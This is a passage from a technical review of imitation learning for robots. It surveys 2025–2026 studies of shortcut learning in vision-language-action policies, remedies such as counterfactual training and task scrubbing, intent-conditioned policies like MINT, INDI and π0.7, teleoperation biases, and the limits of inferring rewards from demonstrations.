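De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine described an earlier form of this problem in 2019 and called it *causal confusion*. Suppose a car's camera can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so a cloned policy can learn to brake when the light is on. But when the policy is driving, the light comes on only after the car brakes, so the policy may never start braking. Covering the dashboard would improve the policy's driving, even though the policy would have less information.

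The cloning loss doesn't distinguish the cause of an action from its effects, or from things that happen to occur alongside it. *Shortcut learning* is the broader term for a network's reliance on features that predict the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere.

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes causal confusion in robots that pack fast-food orders. In the recordings, only one burger remained after the robot had packed the other, and the next step was to pack the fries. When a test began with only one burger, the trained policies skipped the first step as if it were already done.

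### What π0.5 does when it fails

Success rates don't show what a robot did instead of the task, so Chen and colleagues ran 381 attempts by π0.5 under changes designed to reveal this, and labeled each attempt by the behavior it most resembled. π0.5 followed familiar behavior in 69% of attempts, performing the original task in 200, another task from its training data in 59, and a mixture of demonstrated tasks in 5. It performed the changed task, at least approximately, in 27%, and moved without a coherent trajectory in 4%. The corresponding figures for GR00T-N1.7 were 73%, 14% and 13%.

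A second person independently labeled 117 of the attempts and, in 91% of them, agreed with the first about whether the behavior was familiar. The 69% figure depends on which changes the researchers chose. Two of the changes, moving the target 10 cm and rewording the description of its location, could leave the familiar behavior correct. Excluding them raises the figure to 87%.

When the instruction named a new destination in the Spatial group, π0.5 still followed its trajectory to the old one in all 30 attempts. When the researchers changed several parts of an instruction in the Goal group, it performed a different demonstrated task in 21 of 30 attempts. A policy that ignored language would mostly have kept to the original task, so the new wording evidently had some effect, but it led π0.5 to the wrong behavior.

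π0.5 wasn't simply replaying fixed coordinates either. When the researchers moved the target by 10 cm, the arm usually followed it. When they swapped the target with another object, the arm mostly went to the target's old place and reached for whatever stood there. They then combined the two changes, so that the wrong object stood 10 cm from the target's old place. In all nine attempts, the arm adjusted its reach and picked up the wrong object smoothly.

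Chen and colleagues call this pattern *instruction-action binding*. The instruction determines which familiar family of trajectories the robot follows, and the camera images affect only the details of the movement. A well-aimed grasp is therefore poor evidence that the robot has chosen the right object.

### Reading and replacing the internal state

The action head in π0.5 reads a cache of features that the language model computes from the images and the instruction. If the instruction selects a familiar task, the cache should contain some information that identifies the task. Chen and colleagues looked for this information in 45 attempts from the Goal group in which π0.5 performed the wrong demonstrated task.

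For each attempt, they computed the cache for the altered instruction and for each of the ten training instructions, using the same image. They then ranked the training instructions by how similar their caches were to that of the altered instruction. The instruction for the task the robot actually performed ranked first in 34 of the 45 cases, compared with four or five expected by chance and 22 when the ranking used only the instructions' words. The cache therefore held information about the robot's choice that was not in the wording.

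Such a similarity could be a by-product of the choice, so the researchers also kept the image the same and substituted the cache of each training instruction in turn. The predicted movement shifted towards the expert's movement for the substituted task, with an average cosine similarity of 0.44, compared with 0.18 for the other tasks (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). Because only the instruction differed, this is direct evidence that the wording affects which movement π0.5 selects.

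In a longer intervention on 50 pairs of tasks from the Object group, the researchers replaced the current cache at every decision with one computed from the other task's opening image and instruction. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 attempts, and in none of the 200 control attempts. GR00T-N1.7 has no such cache, so they replaced the equivalent features, and the arm ended up nearer the other object in 121 of 200 attempts.

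Neither policy completed the original task or the substituted one in any of these attempts. The substitute features included the other task's image as well as its instruction, and they never updated, so the action head had no current view of the scene. This intervention shows that the features steer the arm, but not how much of that steering comes from language.

### Why the training data permit this

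Both policies use flow matching, whose ideal network moves each noisy action towards the average of the recorded actions that fit it, given the observation and instruction. If every recording of an instruction follows nearly the same path, the observation adds almost nothing to that average:

average of a, given (x, observation, instruction) ≈ average of a, given (x, instruction)

Here x is the noisy action and a is the recorded one. A network that retrieves a stored movement for each instruction can then achieve almost the same loss as one that finds the named object in the image. Other cloning losses have the same weakness. Training therefore permits this shortcut, though a given network may not learn it.

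More recordings of the same kind don't remove the ambiguity. Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 on 25%, 50% and 100% of the original LIBERO demonstrations. The success rate in every counterfactual test stayed at least 34 percentage points below the rate on the unaltered tasks. In the Object group, success with swapped positions fell from 40% to 24% as the data grew. They trained only once on each amount of data, so that fall may be chance, but the gap showed no sign of closing.

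### Adding demonstrations that require a different action

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose showing the policy the same instruction in scenes that require different actions. They call this *equivariant counterfactual training* (ECT) because the action changes with the scene. In simulation, they mirrored recorded scenes, so that an object on the left moved to the right, and mirrored the gripper's path to match. A controller then carried out the new path, and they kept the new recording only if the task succeeded.

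ECT also changes how training uses the recordings. Each update includes an original and its altered partner, and adds up their ordinary imitation losses:

L(scene, instruction, action) + L(changed scene, same instruction, changed action)

π0.5's average success with swapped positions rose from 36% to 59%, and its success with new requests rose from 21% to 28%. The starting figure of 36% is higher than the official policy's 27% because both policies in this comparison kept the language model fixed during fine-tuning. Most of the gain came from the added recordings. Without the pairing, they raised success with swapped positions to 56%. GR00T-N1.7 improved from 1% to 20% with the added data, although part of that gain may come from training on all four groups together.

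For this to work, the image has to show which action is right. In an early version, the researchers mirrored the Object scenes from front to back, and success on the unaltered tasks fell from 94% to 24%. The main objects stayed in similar parts of the camera image while the correct reach changed, so the data paired different actions with images that were hard to tell apart. Mirroring the scenes from left to right avoided the problem, as did shifting the objects in addition to mirroring.

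The policy learned only the distinctions that the new recordings contained. When the instruction named a new destination in the Spatial group, the official π0.5 still put the bowl at the old destination in 29 of 30 attempts, while the ECT version did so in 3 of 30. When the instruction named a new object, both still picked up the bowl. Every Spatial instruction in the training data names the same black bowl, so neither policy had needed to use the object's name.

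The researchers also tested ECT on a real UR5e arm, training each policy on 400 demonstrations. The standard policy was trained on 100 demonstrations for each of four objects, all in a single layout. The ECT policies were trained on 25 demonstrations per object in each of four layouts. "New positions" in the table are places where neither the objects nor the box had been during training.

| Policy | Familiar layout | New positions | Two cans swapped |
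|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 20 |
| ECT data only | 37 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 12 of 14 |
| ECT data with paired training | 37 of 40 | 35 of 40 | 20 of 20 |

The swapped-can test used separate ECT policies trained without the layout that matched the swap. The results fit the finding in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* that extra demonstrations in the same places soon stop helping. But the four layouts varied both the images and the actions. A control with four different-looking layouts that all needed the same reach would have separated the two effects.

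Some datasets already contain suitable pairs. In CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, the same instruction appears in scenes with drawers and switches in different places. Training π0.5 on these recordings in pairs raised the rate at which it completed five tasks in a row from 58% to 76%, without new demonstrations. Each figure comes from a single training run.

### When the scene replaces the instruction

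A policy can also infer the task from the scene and make little use of the instruction. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one VLA with instructions and another without them. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark, the VLA trained with instructions succeeded 47.8% of the time and the one trained without them 44.6%. In many robot datasets, an operator repeats one task in a fixed scene, so a cabinet in the image nearly always means the task is to open it.

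The same comparison on LIBERO shows when instructions become necessary.

| Group | Trained with instructions | Trained without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three groups, the scene identifies the task. The ten Goal tasks share a scene, so a policy without instructions has to guess, and it's right about one time in ten. Lian and colleagues express the general limit as

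I(instruction; action | scene) ≤ H(instruction | scene)

The left side is the information the instruction and action share once the scene is known. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. If each scene comes with only one instruction, the right side is zero, and the recordings contain no evidence of how the action should depend on the instruction.

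The proposed remedy adds a training term that favors action features that predict the instruction better than the scene alone does. It raised success on SimplerEnv, another simulated benchmark, from 55.2% to 66.5%. However, the term would not help with data where the scene already identifies the instruction perfectly, because the action features could not improve the prediction.

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) took policies trained with instructions and tested them without any. Average success on LIBERO fell from 97% to 69% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 97% to 52% for π0.5, and from 94% to 19% for π0. The paper also introduces LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that keeps the LIBERO scenes but assigns different, feasible tasks. π0.5 completed the new task in 13% of attempts and the scene's old task in 61%. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4% and the old one in 79%.

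Some of these failures occurred even though the policy could perform the new task. When Fang and colleagues removed the old task's object from one group of scenes and kept the instructions the same, average success across the three policies rose from 20% to 40%. The policies had apparently been moving the arm toward the familiar object instead of the requested one.

A policy can also do perfectly with one kind of instruction and worse than chance with another. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* tests whether a robot picks up the correct one of two objects when the instruction identifies it by position ("top" or "bottom") or by color ("red" or "blue"). GR00T-N1.6, an earlier version of GR00T-N1.7, chose correctly 100% of the time with positions but only 5% of the time with colors, where guessing would score about 50%. This is probably because "red"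 went with a downward movement in training, so the arm still moved down when the red object was at the top.

Two other policies failed differently in the same test. Being-H0.5 tended to choose the upper object regardless of the instruction, so it scored 95% for "red" and 45% for "blue". π0.5 scored between 35% and 70% and often stopped early.

The misleading cue may have nothing to do with the task. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained policies on two LIBERO tasks, each seen from its own camera angle, then swapped the angles for testing. π0 and π0.5 attempted the task that matched the camera angle, instead of the requested one, in 99% and 100% of these tests. A smaller policy, SmolVLA, never did this, but it completed the requested task in only 10% of tests. When the researchers replaced SmolVLA's vision-language model with an earlier one,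 it followed the camera angle in 45% of tests. All these policies were trained on the same recordings, so the data alone did not determine which shortcut a policy learned.

Gerigk and colleagues reduced this reliance with *task scrubbing*. During training, a second network tries to identify the task from the image features, while the policy's visual part learns to make that harder, so the instruction becomes the more dependable source. When the camera angles were swapped, π0's success rose from 0% to 48%, and it no longer chose the task based on the angle. For π0.5, scrubbing worked in only two of three training runs, and average success in the original pairings fell from 66% to 45%.

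On a real two-armed robot, the misleading cues were the color of a cup and a towel in the background. Scrubbing raised the success of one SmolVLA variant from 0% to 100% when the cues no longer matched the instruction. But the method needs a task label for every recording, and the researchers tested it only on pairs of tasks. They also chose the strength of the scrubbing partly by how well the policy did with mismatched cues, so anyone doing the same would need counterfactual tests first.

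### Are instructions ignored, or do they retrieve old movements?

Fang and colleagues emphasize policies that ignore instructions, while Chen and colleagues emphasize policies that respond to an instruction by repeating a memorized movement. The difference depends largely on what identified the task in the training data. Suppose the operators at the table with the cup and the laptop also record a second task, taking the cup to the sink.

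| Recordings | What the policy needs to fit them |
|---|---|
| Laptop open on trips across the table and closed on trips to the sink, always in the same place | Either the scene or the instruction |
| Laptop open in the same place for both tasks | The instruction |
| Laptop open in many places for both tasks | The instruction for the destination and the scene for the route |

LIBERO's Spatial, Object and Long groups resemble the first row, and Goal resembles the second. Chen and colleagues labeled π0.5's attempts, and their labels fit this pattern. π0.5 performed another demonstrated task in 44 of 120 Goal attempts but in 15 of 261 attempts in the other groups, where its most common error was to repeat the original task. Those repetitions could come from either shortcut, so the study's clearest evidence that instructions retrieve movements comes from Goal, where the task can't be identified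 from the scene.

Swapping object positions doesn't separate the two explanations either, because the requested object's old position is also where the gripper goes in the scene's original task. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, separated them by keeping each scene unchanged, requesting a different object in it, and recording where the gripper first closed. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to the position used in the scene's original task. π0, π0-FAST and, in most attempts, π0.5 went to the position where the requested object had stood in its own training task.

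All six policies had learned LIBERO tasks, so a network's design and earlier training help determine which cue it uses when either is enough. The same model can also take different shortcuts after training on different data. In the two-task experiment by Gerigk and colleagues, π0.5 followed the camera angle, but here it mostly followed the instruction to a memorized place.

Zhang and colleagues then asked whether π0.5 had failed to locate the moved object or had located it but reached elsewhere. They measured *attention*, the weight that a transformer gives to one part of its input while processing another. When processing the object's name, π0.5 gave the image region with the moved object 6.4 times the average attention, and π0 gave it about the average. Both policies started from the same vision-language model and were fine-tuned on the same LIBERO demonstrations, but this difference was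 already present before that fine-tuning.

In π0.5, the instruction can influence the action by two routes. The image features can combine with the object's name and carry the object's location to the action head, or the action head can use the words directly. When the objects were swapped, π0.5 reached the requested one in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. π0.5 was therefore already using the object's current location, but the direct route often sent the arm to where the object used to be. In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct route blocked, so a test in those scenes would not reveal the conflict.

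The researchers used this finding to design a correction that amplifies the effect of the route through the image and removes the effect of the direct route, without retraining. In the Object group with swapped positions, success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%, while average success on the original LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 95.2%. They tuned the correction on starting positions that also appear in the evaluation, so the gain on entirely new tasks may be smaller.

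The two shortcuts need different remedies. Fang and colleagues proposed comparing a policy's actions with and without the instruction and exaggerating the difference, which raised π0.5's success on LIBERO-CF from 13% to 17%. But this strengthens every effect of the instruction, including the recall of old locations. When Zhang and colleagues applied the method to swapped objects, π0.5 reached a can of alphabet soup in only 5 of 50 attempts, down from 21. Most of the time, the gripper closed on the butter now in the soup's old place.

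### Would a reward learner do better?

Most of these policies had been fine-tuned on a narrow benchmark, where a few scenes and instructions repeat many times and shortcuts are easy to learn. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test general-purpose use without such fine-tuning. Broader training may help, since Physical Intelligence claims that its newer π0.7 model can combine skills from different contexts. Even after ECT, though, π0.5 succeeded less often in the counterfactual tests than on unaltered tasks in every group.

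None of these experiments included a reward learner, but one trained on the same unvaried recordings would face the same ambiguity. A reward for reaching a soup can and a reward for reaching the can's usual spot would fit the recordings equally well, just as rewards based on the laptop and on the table's center did in the cup example. Practice wouldn't resolve the ambiguity, because no demonstration shows what a person would do once the can has moved.

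Even the correct reward does little for performance in changed scenes if the robot practices only in familiar ones. Chen and colleagues further trained a fine-tuned π0.5 with reinforcement learning, using a simulator that rewarded actual success on the original tasks. Success during this training rose from about 80% to 88%, but success with swapped positions and new requests stayed within 4 percentage points of its starting level in every group. Unlike the reward learner in the cup example, which planned a new route after the laptop moved, this policy did no new planning or practice when the objects moved.

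## Can intent be taught without a reward?

Several projects in 2026 kept the cloning objective but added a variable to represent the purpose of the movement. The policy, or a person guiding it, first sets this variable, and the policy then chooses an action to match. Ideally, the variable would be the operator's intention, which an ordinary clone leaves implicit. In practice, it can be anything that helps predict the recorded actions, and the projects used very different variables.

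### MINT: the slow part of a movement

*Mimic Intent, Not Just Trajectories* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) argues that VLAs generalize poorly because they copy raw trajectories. Its method, MINT, separates the overall shape of a movement from its details and treats the shape as the intent.

MINT uses the *discrete cosine transform*, which rewrites a sequence as a mixture of slow and fast waves. For an action chunk with H values A₀, A₁, … along one direction of movement, it computes

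Fₖ = Σ Aₕ cos[π(h + ½)k / H]

where the sum runs over h from 0 to H − 1. F₀ is the sum of the values, and higher values of k correspond to faster waves. Suppose that four points on the right-hand route in the cup example lie 0, 40, 40 and 0 cm to the right of the table's center. The four coefficients are then 80, 0, −57 and 0. If the operator's hand also shakes by 2 cm, first one way and then the other, they become 80, 2, −57 and 5. The shaking shows up mostly in the last coefficient, which measures the fastest wave.

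An encoder then converts each chunk into tokens at several scales, one at the first scale and more at each later one. In training, a decoder reconstructs the chunk from the first token alone, then from the first two scales, and so on. The main loss sums the coefficient errors across these reconstructions. Because one token can't describe the whole chunk, the first token captures whatever reduces the error most, which for a smooth arm movement is the slow component. Huang and colleagues call this first token the *intent token* and the rest *execution tokens*. The policy predicts the intent token first, then the execution tokens one scale at a time.

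The transform may contribute less to this separation than the paper suggests. The squared error in the coefficients is proportional to the squared error in the original chunk, except that errors in the average value count double. Yet on LIBERO-Long, training each scale on the coefficients gave a success rate of 93.4%, compared with 82.8% for training on the original values. The two versions may have measured error differently.

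MINT's larger version succeeded on 98.3% of LIBERO tasks, compared with 96.9% for π0.5. On LIBERO-Plus, which varies conditions such as camera angle, lighting and object layout, it scored 80.1%, ahead of OpenVLA-OFT at 71.4% and π0.5 at 65.0%. The paper's introduction lists a 15% gain over OpenVLA-OFT, but in the results the 15-point lead is over π0.5. When the robot started in a different pose, π0.5 scored 50.3% and MINT 42.4%.

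The most striking result concerns learning an unfamiliar task from one demonstration. The researchers trained a small version of MINT without language, took the intent token from the demonstration, and held it fixed while the policy generated execution tokens for the current scene. They compared this with replaying the demonstration and with fine-tuning a language-conditioned version on that demonstration.

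| Use of the demonstration | New task | New layout | Longer task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay it | 28% | 12% | 4% |
| Fine-tune on it | 42% | 8% | 0% |
| Inject its intent token | 90% | 68% | 72% |

Fine-tuning a network on one demonstration is a weak comparison because it can easily damage what the network has already learned. A better control would give the policy a few points along the demonstrated path, to test whether the token encodes more than a rough route.

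The slow component of a movement is not the same as its purpose. On the left-hand route in the cup example, the coefficients change sign, to −80, 0, 57 and 0, although operators who go left have the same goal as those who go right. An operator carrying a full cup and one carrying an empty cup might also follow the same path for different reasons. The paper names some groups of similar intent tokens "Move forward" and "Clockwise Rotation", which describe movements rather than purposes.

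The two coincide when similar movements serve similar purposes. On a real robot, MINT learned to stack blocks and then stacked cups far better than the other policies, although cup stacking was not among its target tasks. But if somebody moved the laptop onto the left-hand route, an intent token from a left-hand demonstration would still specify a sweep to the left, and the execution tokens would have to undo it.

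### Act with Intent: a description from another model

In *Act with Intent*, Lee, Mo and Han (2026) define intent as the local objective that the coming movement should achieve under the instruction. Because recordings don't include intent, they obtain it from a *teacher*, a separate vision-language model used only during training. For each segment of about 1.6 seconds, the teacher receives the opening image, the instruction, a rough summary of the motor commands and a video of what happened. They prompt it to reason briefly, then state in one sentence what the segment accomplished.

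The policy never receives the video. It learns to predict the teacher's interpretation from the current image, the instruction and the robot's joint positions. The main target is a set of internal features that the teacher computes while processing the evidence. The written sentence and the image at the end of the segment are secondary targets. The full loss is

L = L_action + 0.5 L_intent + 0.5 L_image + 0.5 L_text + 0.1 L_mismatch

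L_action is the ordinary imitation loss. The next three terms measure how far the policy's predictions are from the three targets. In about half of the training updates, the layers that generate the action can't use the image or instruction directly and have to rely on the predicted intent. In those updates, L_mismatch also penalizes the policy if an intent taken from another example works nearly as well as the one predicted for the current example.

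The method, called INDI, raised the success rate of GR00T-N1.7 on SimplerEnv-Bridge from 64.3% to 84.7%. Nearly three-quarters of that gain came from one of the four tasks, putting an eggplant in a basket, where success rose from 36% to 96%. On RoboCasa, the average rose from 64.1% to 70.3%. π0.5 gained 6.5 percentage points on each benchmark. On a real two-armed robot, success rose from 62.0% to 68.7% across four tasks, each tested with familiar objects, new objects and added clutter.

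Lee and colleagues then compared the full method with partial versions on SimplerEnv-Bridge, using a single evaluation run.

| Training targets besides the action | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 61.5% |
| Text and end image | 60.0% |
| Text and end image, with unsupervised intent features | 57.0% |
| Text and end image, with intent features trained to predict the end image | 68.0% |
| Teacher's intent features only | 76.0% |
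| Teacher's intent features, text and end image | 85.5% |

The extra network capacity therefore doesn't explain the gain, and predicting the end of the segment explains only part of it.

They also ran a test that would have been useful for MINT, comparing pairs of recordings with the same objective but dissimilar movements to pairs with different objectives but similar movements. The policy's intent features were more alike in the first group, with an average similarity of 0.150 compared with −0.017 in the second. The gap is modest but unlikely to be due to chance. Recordings with the same objective may also share objects and scenery, which could account for some of the gap.

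The features affect what the robot does. When the researchers replaced the task-specific part of the features with values from another task, the robot completed its own task 45.2% of the time, compared with 84.5% when the values came from the same task. Values from a late stage of the spoon task made the robot skip the grasp, move to the towel and press down with an empty gripper.

### What happens if the teacher is wrong?

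Switching the teacher to Qwen3.5-9B sharply reduced success, to 54.5%, which is lower than with no teacher. But that model's features barely varied from one segment to the next, so the policy could eliminate most of the intent loss with a nearly constant prediction. The experiment therefore shows the effect of an uninformative teacher and does not test a mistaken one.

Random mistakes would mostly add noise, but a consistent mistake could be harder to detect. Suppose the teacher described every left-hand detour as "moves the cup to the left side of the table". This is a fair summary of 1.6 seconds of video, and it would accompany the same actions in every recording. The policy could learn to predict this description and still imitate the operators perfectly. Neither the action loss nor the intent loss would show that the policy had learned the wrong purpose, which would matter if somebody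 moved the laptop to the left.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for incorrect intents and cannot revise one when the robot's experience contradicts it. They also used only successful demonstrations. Meltzoff's 18-month-olds worked out what an adult was trying to do from the adult's failed attempts, and it is not yet known whether the teacher could do the same.

### Does it help to write out the reasoning?

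Some policies write an explanation or plan before they act. Lee and colleagues collected published results in which ECoT, an early example, scores 20.1% on SimplerEnv-Bridge and OpenVLA, which acts without such text, scores 1.0%. These figures come from different evaluations, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much the reasoning helps.

INDI provides a controlled comparison for reasoning used only in training. In one version, the main target came from features the teacher computed while writing its reasoning and final sentence. This version succeeded 79.5% of the time, compared with 61.5% for the policy without a teacher and 85.5% when the features were computed from the evidence itself. The teacher may have lost some useful information when it put its interpretation into words.

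A robot that generates a correct explanation may still not act on it. VLAs often respond to a person's instruction with a familiar movement that doesn't match it, and they could do the same with text they generated themselves.

### π0.7: labels, subtasks and pictures of the next step

π0.7, a five-billion-parameter VLA from Physical Intelligence, takes much of this information as input. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, expand the usual instruction into a longer prompt.

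| Part of the prompt | Source in training | Source when the robot is working |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask, such as "pick up the peeler" | Human annotators | A person or a second policy |
| Subgoal images of the near future | Later frames or generated images | An image generator |
| Speed | Length of the episode | Set faster than most recordings of the task |
| Quality, from 1 to 5 | Human annotators | Always 5 |
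| Mistake | Human annotators | Always "false" |

The policy still learns to predict recorded actions, now from the prompt as well as the observation. Training randomly omits parts of the prompt so that the policy can work without them. The labels also allow training on failures and on recordings from earlier models, including the specialized π*0.6 policies. π0.7 roughly matches the performance of those specialized policies.

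A subgoal image can specify details that are hard to put into words, such as how a folded shirt should look. It can also help the robot depart from its training data. Ai and colleagues had recordings of robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave, but none of the reverse. Generated subgoal images were critical to π0.7's success when they asked it to move food from the microwave to the fridge. This is encouraging after the counterfactual failures of earlier VLAs, although the image generator adds knowledge from its own pretraining on web data.

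The best evidence that π0.7 can adapt its movements comes from folding shirts. Physical Intelligence had collected folding data mainly on small, light arms, and none on a pair of larger, heavier UR5e arms. π0.7 succeeded in 80% of its attempts with the UR5e arms. Ten experienced operators, who had also never folded shirts with those arms, succeeded in 80.6%. On the small arms, operators often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the UR5e, π0.7 grasped the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms better. It therefore achieved the same outcome with a different movement instead of literally copying the demonstrations.

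### How new was the air-fryer task?

π0.7 could not load a sweet potato into an air fryer when given only the overall task. It succeeded when a person coached it through the steps with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then used the coaching sessions to train a second policy that issues the instructions. Across five tasks, this automatic coach did about as well as the human one, and nobody had to teleoperate the robot to teach it any of them.

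Ai and colleagues say that their robot data contained no episodes of this task, though similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in outside datasets. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, Physical Intelligence found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer and some footage from DROID. The Decoder points out that the DROID footage shows an arm opening an air-fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is very close to the supposedly new task. The company calls the episodes "quite different" from what its mobile robot did.

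Both descriptions are reasonable. The sequence of steps was not new, but carrying it out on a different robot with a different object still required some generalization. Ai and colleagues concede that in such a large dataset it is hard to tell which tasks are truly unseen, and argue that generalization consists of recombining familiar skills. Removing those episodes and retraining could show how much they mattered. The researchers instead removed the 20% of their data with the most varied tasks. This hurt performance on short unfamiliar tasks much more than removing a random 20%, but it doesn't show how much the air-fryer result depended on a few close matches.

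The coaching result also provides little evidence about whether π0.7 understood the purpose of the task. The person knew that the potato had to go into the air fryer and chose the order of the steps. The automatic coach learned by imitating that person's instructions, so it too may have copied them without learning their purpose. For example, a coach that had learned to say "pass to the left of the laptop" might keep saying it after the laptop had moved.

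### Can a subgoal replace a reward?

Like a reward, a subgoal specifies an outcome and leaves the robot some freedom in how to reach it, as the shirt-folding result shows. It also lets a person redirect the robot without recording new demonstrations. But it doesn't provide a scale for comparing outcomes. The subgoal "the cup is on the far side of the table" doesn't specify how much farther the robot should carry the cup to avoid the laptop, whereas the reward weights inferred from the 100 cup demonstrations imply about 2 m. If every route had some drawback, the subgoal would not identify the least bad one or indicate when waiting would be better.

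π0.7's quality labels come closer to providing such a scale. By Bayes' rule, a policy that has learned the labels perfectly chooses actions in proportion to

p(a | o, quality 5) ∝ p(a | o) × p(quality 5 | o, a)

Suppose annotators gave a 5 to half of the left-hand trips with the cup, 90% of the right-hand trips and neither of the trips straight over the laptop. Asking for quality 5 would then reduce the share of left-hand trips from 60% to 47%, raise the right-hand share from 38% to 53% and reduce the share over the laptop from 2% to 0%. Ai and colleagues can also exaggerate the effect of the labels. In the ideal case, the weakest setting they report would raise the right-hand share to 71%.

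The second factor works much like a reward, and it comes from people's judgments of the results rather than from the imitation loss. But π0.7 takes the score as an input and doesn't output one, so it can't use the score to judge what it has just done. Annotators also haven't scored any trips with the laptop in a new place, so the policy would have to extrapolate from the trips they did score.

An engineer could score the current camera image by how closely it matches a subgoal image, but this scale would be based on appearance. A cup that stops 10 cm short might score worse than a few drops of coffee on the keyboard because it changes more of the image.

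## What happens when demonstrators make mistakes or have habits?

π0.7's annotators mark mistakes and score the quality of each episode. Without such labels, a learner receives the operators' slips and habits along with their skilled behavior. Some of those habits come from the equipment, because a person may move differently through a robot than with their own hands.

### How teleoperation changes behavior

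*How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) describes virtual-reality controllers and the SpaceMouse, a knob that the operator pushes and twists, as the dominant teleoperation devices. *Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2025) warns that operators tend to demonstrate a movement poorly when the device makes it awkward, and that the policy may learn the flaws. That project let operators trigger ready-made movements by voice or button during a demonstration, and training on the resulting recordings produced better policies.

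Delay also distorts demonstrations. An operator who sees the arm's motion late may overshoot and correct, or move in short steps with pauses. Without touch feedback, operators may squeeze too hard, or lower an object slowly until they see it make contact. *XRoboToolKit-T* (2026) points out that robotic surgery has established standards for both delay and touch feedback.

Touch feedback alone doesn't always improve the data. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) compared demonstrations made with visual feedback, touch feedback or both. In one of the two tasks, touch feedback alone produced more feasible but more varied movements, and the resulting policy succeeded less often than one trained on demonstrations made with visual feedback. Combining the two types of feedback gave the highest success rate in both tasks.

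What operators can see also affects how they demonstrate a task. If the camera shows the left side of the table more clearly, operators may go left because it feels safer. They may also respond to something that the policy's cameras don't show. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) notes that demonstrations can then seem inconsistent given the policy's inputs, even if they are consistent given what the operator saw.

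Pressure to work fast can change which risks people take. Suppose a company pays operators per recording, and 10 of 100 now carry the cup straight over the laptop, while 55 go left and 35 go right. The fitted penalty for passing over the laptop falls from 4.54 to about 2.8, even though the operators want to avoid spilling on the laptop as much as before.

A policy trained by behavior cloning reproduces all of the demonstrators' mistakes and habits, roughly as often as they appear in the data. Reward inference has to account for them when estimating what the demonstrators wanted, and may incorrectly treat them as preferences.

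### The noisily rational demonstrator

The standard explanation for imperfect behavior is the *Boltzmann model*, also called noisy rationality:

P(action | state) = exp(β × Q(state, action)) / Z

Q is the best total reward the person could expect after taking the action, and Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. β sets how reliably the person picks better actions. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best action. For a single choice between routes, the maximum entropy model used for the cup has the same form, with β absorbed into the weights.

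Under this model, the more reward a mistake loses, the rarer it is. The model doesn't account for habits, so a robot using it treats any consistent tendency as evidence about the reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give the example of someone who operates a robot arm badly because the controls are unfamiliar, which leads the robot to infer the wrong goal.

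In the cup example, the operators' preference for left over right produced a length weight of 2.28 per meter. Suppose that the true weight is only 1, and that the rest of the lean to the left comes from the camera angle. More generally, for any length weight w between 0 and 2.28, the same counts fit perfectly with

camera effect = 0.46 − 0.2w

laptop penalty = 2.94 + 0.7w

where the camera effect is a bonus for going left that has nothing to do with the task.

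| | No camera effect | Camera effect of 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| Length weight | 2.28 | 1 |
| Laptop penalty | 4.54 | 3.64 |
| Extra carrying worth accepting to avoid the laptop | 2.0 m | 3.6 m |
| Original shares: left, right, straight | 60%, 38%, 2% | 60%, 38%, 2% |
| Shares with the laptop moved left: straight, right, left | 83%, 17%, 0.3% | 66%, 33%, 1% |

The original counts can't distinguish these accounts. Both rewards also rank the straight route first after the laptop moves, so a robot that always takes the best route would behave the same under either. But if the only way around the laptop were 3 m longer than the way over it, a robot using the first reward would carry the cup over the keyboard, while one using the second would go around.

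More recordings of the same kind would make the error harder to notice. With 10,000 demonstrations in the same proportions, the estimate of the length weight would stay at 2.28, which is wrong, but its standard error would shrink from about 1 to 0.1, making it look more reliable.

### Can behavior alone separate goals from biases?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior alone isn't enough to separate what a person wants from their mistakes and habits. They describe a person as a reward R plus a *planner* p, which turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains the person's skill, habits and biases. A learner observes only the policy π = p(R) and has to infer both R and p from it.

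Every reward is compatible with every policy, because some planner always connects them. The simplest such planner ignores the reward and outputs π regardless. Several absurd accounts therefore fit the cup operators perfectly:

- They want nothing, and take these routes out of pure habit.
- They value each recorded movement for its own sake.
- They dislike each recorded movement, and always choose what they like least.
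- They want to spill coffee on the laptop and are consistently bad at it.

Varying the scene can shrink the set of rewards that would explain a rational person's behavior, but it doesn't remove this ambiguity, because the proof already assumes that the learner knows what the person would do in every state.

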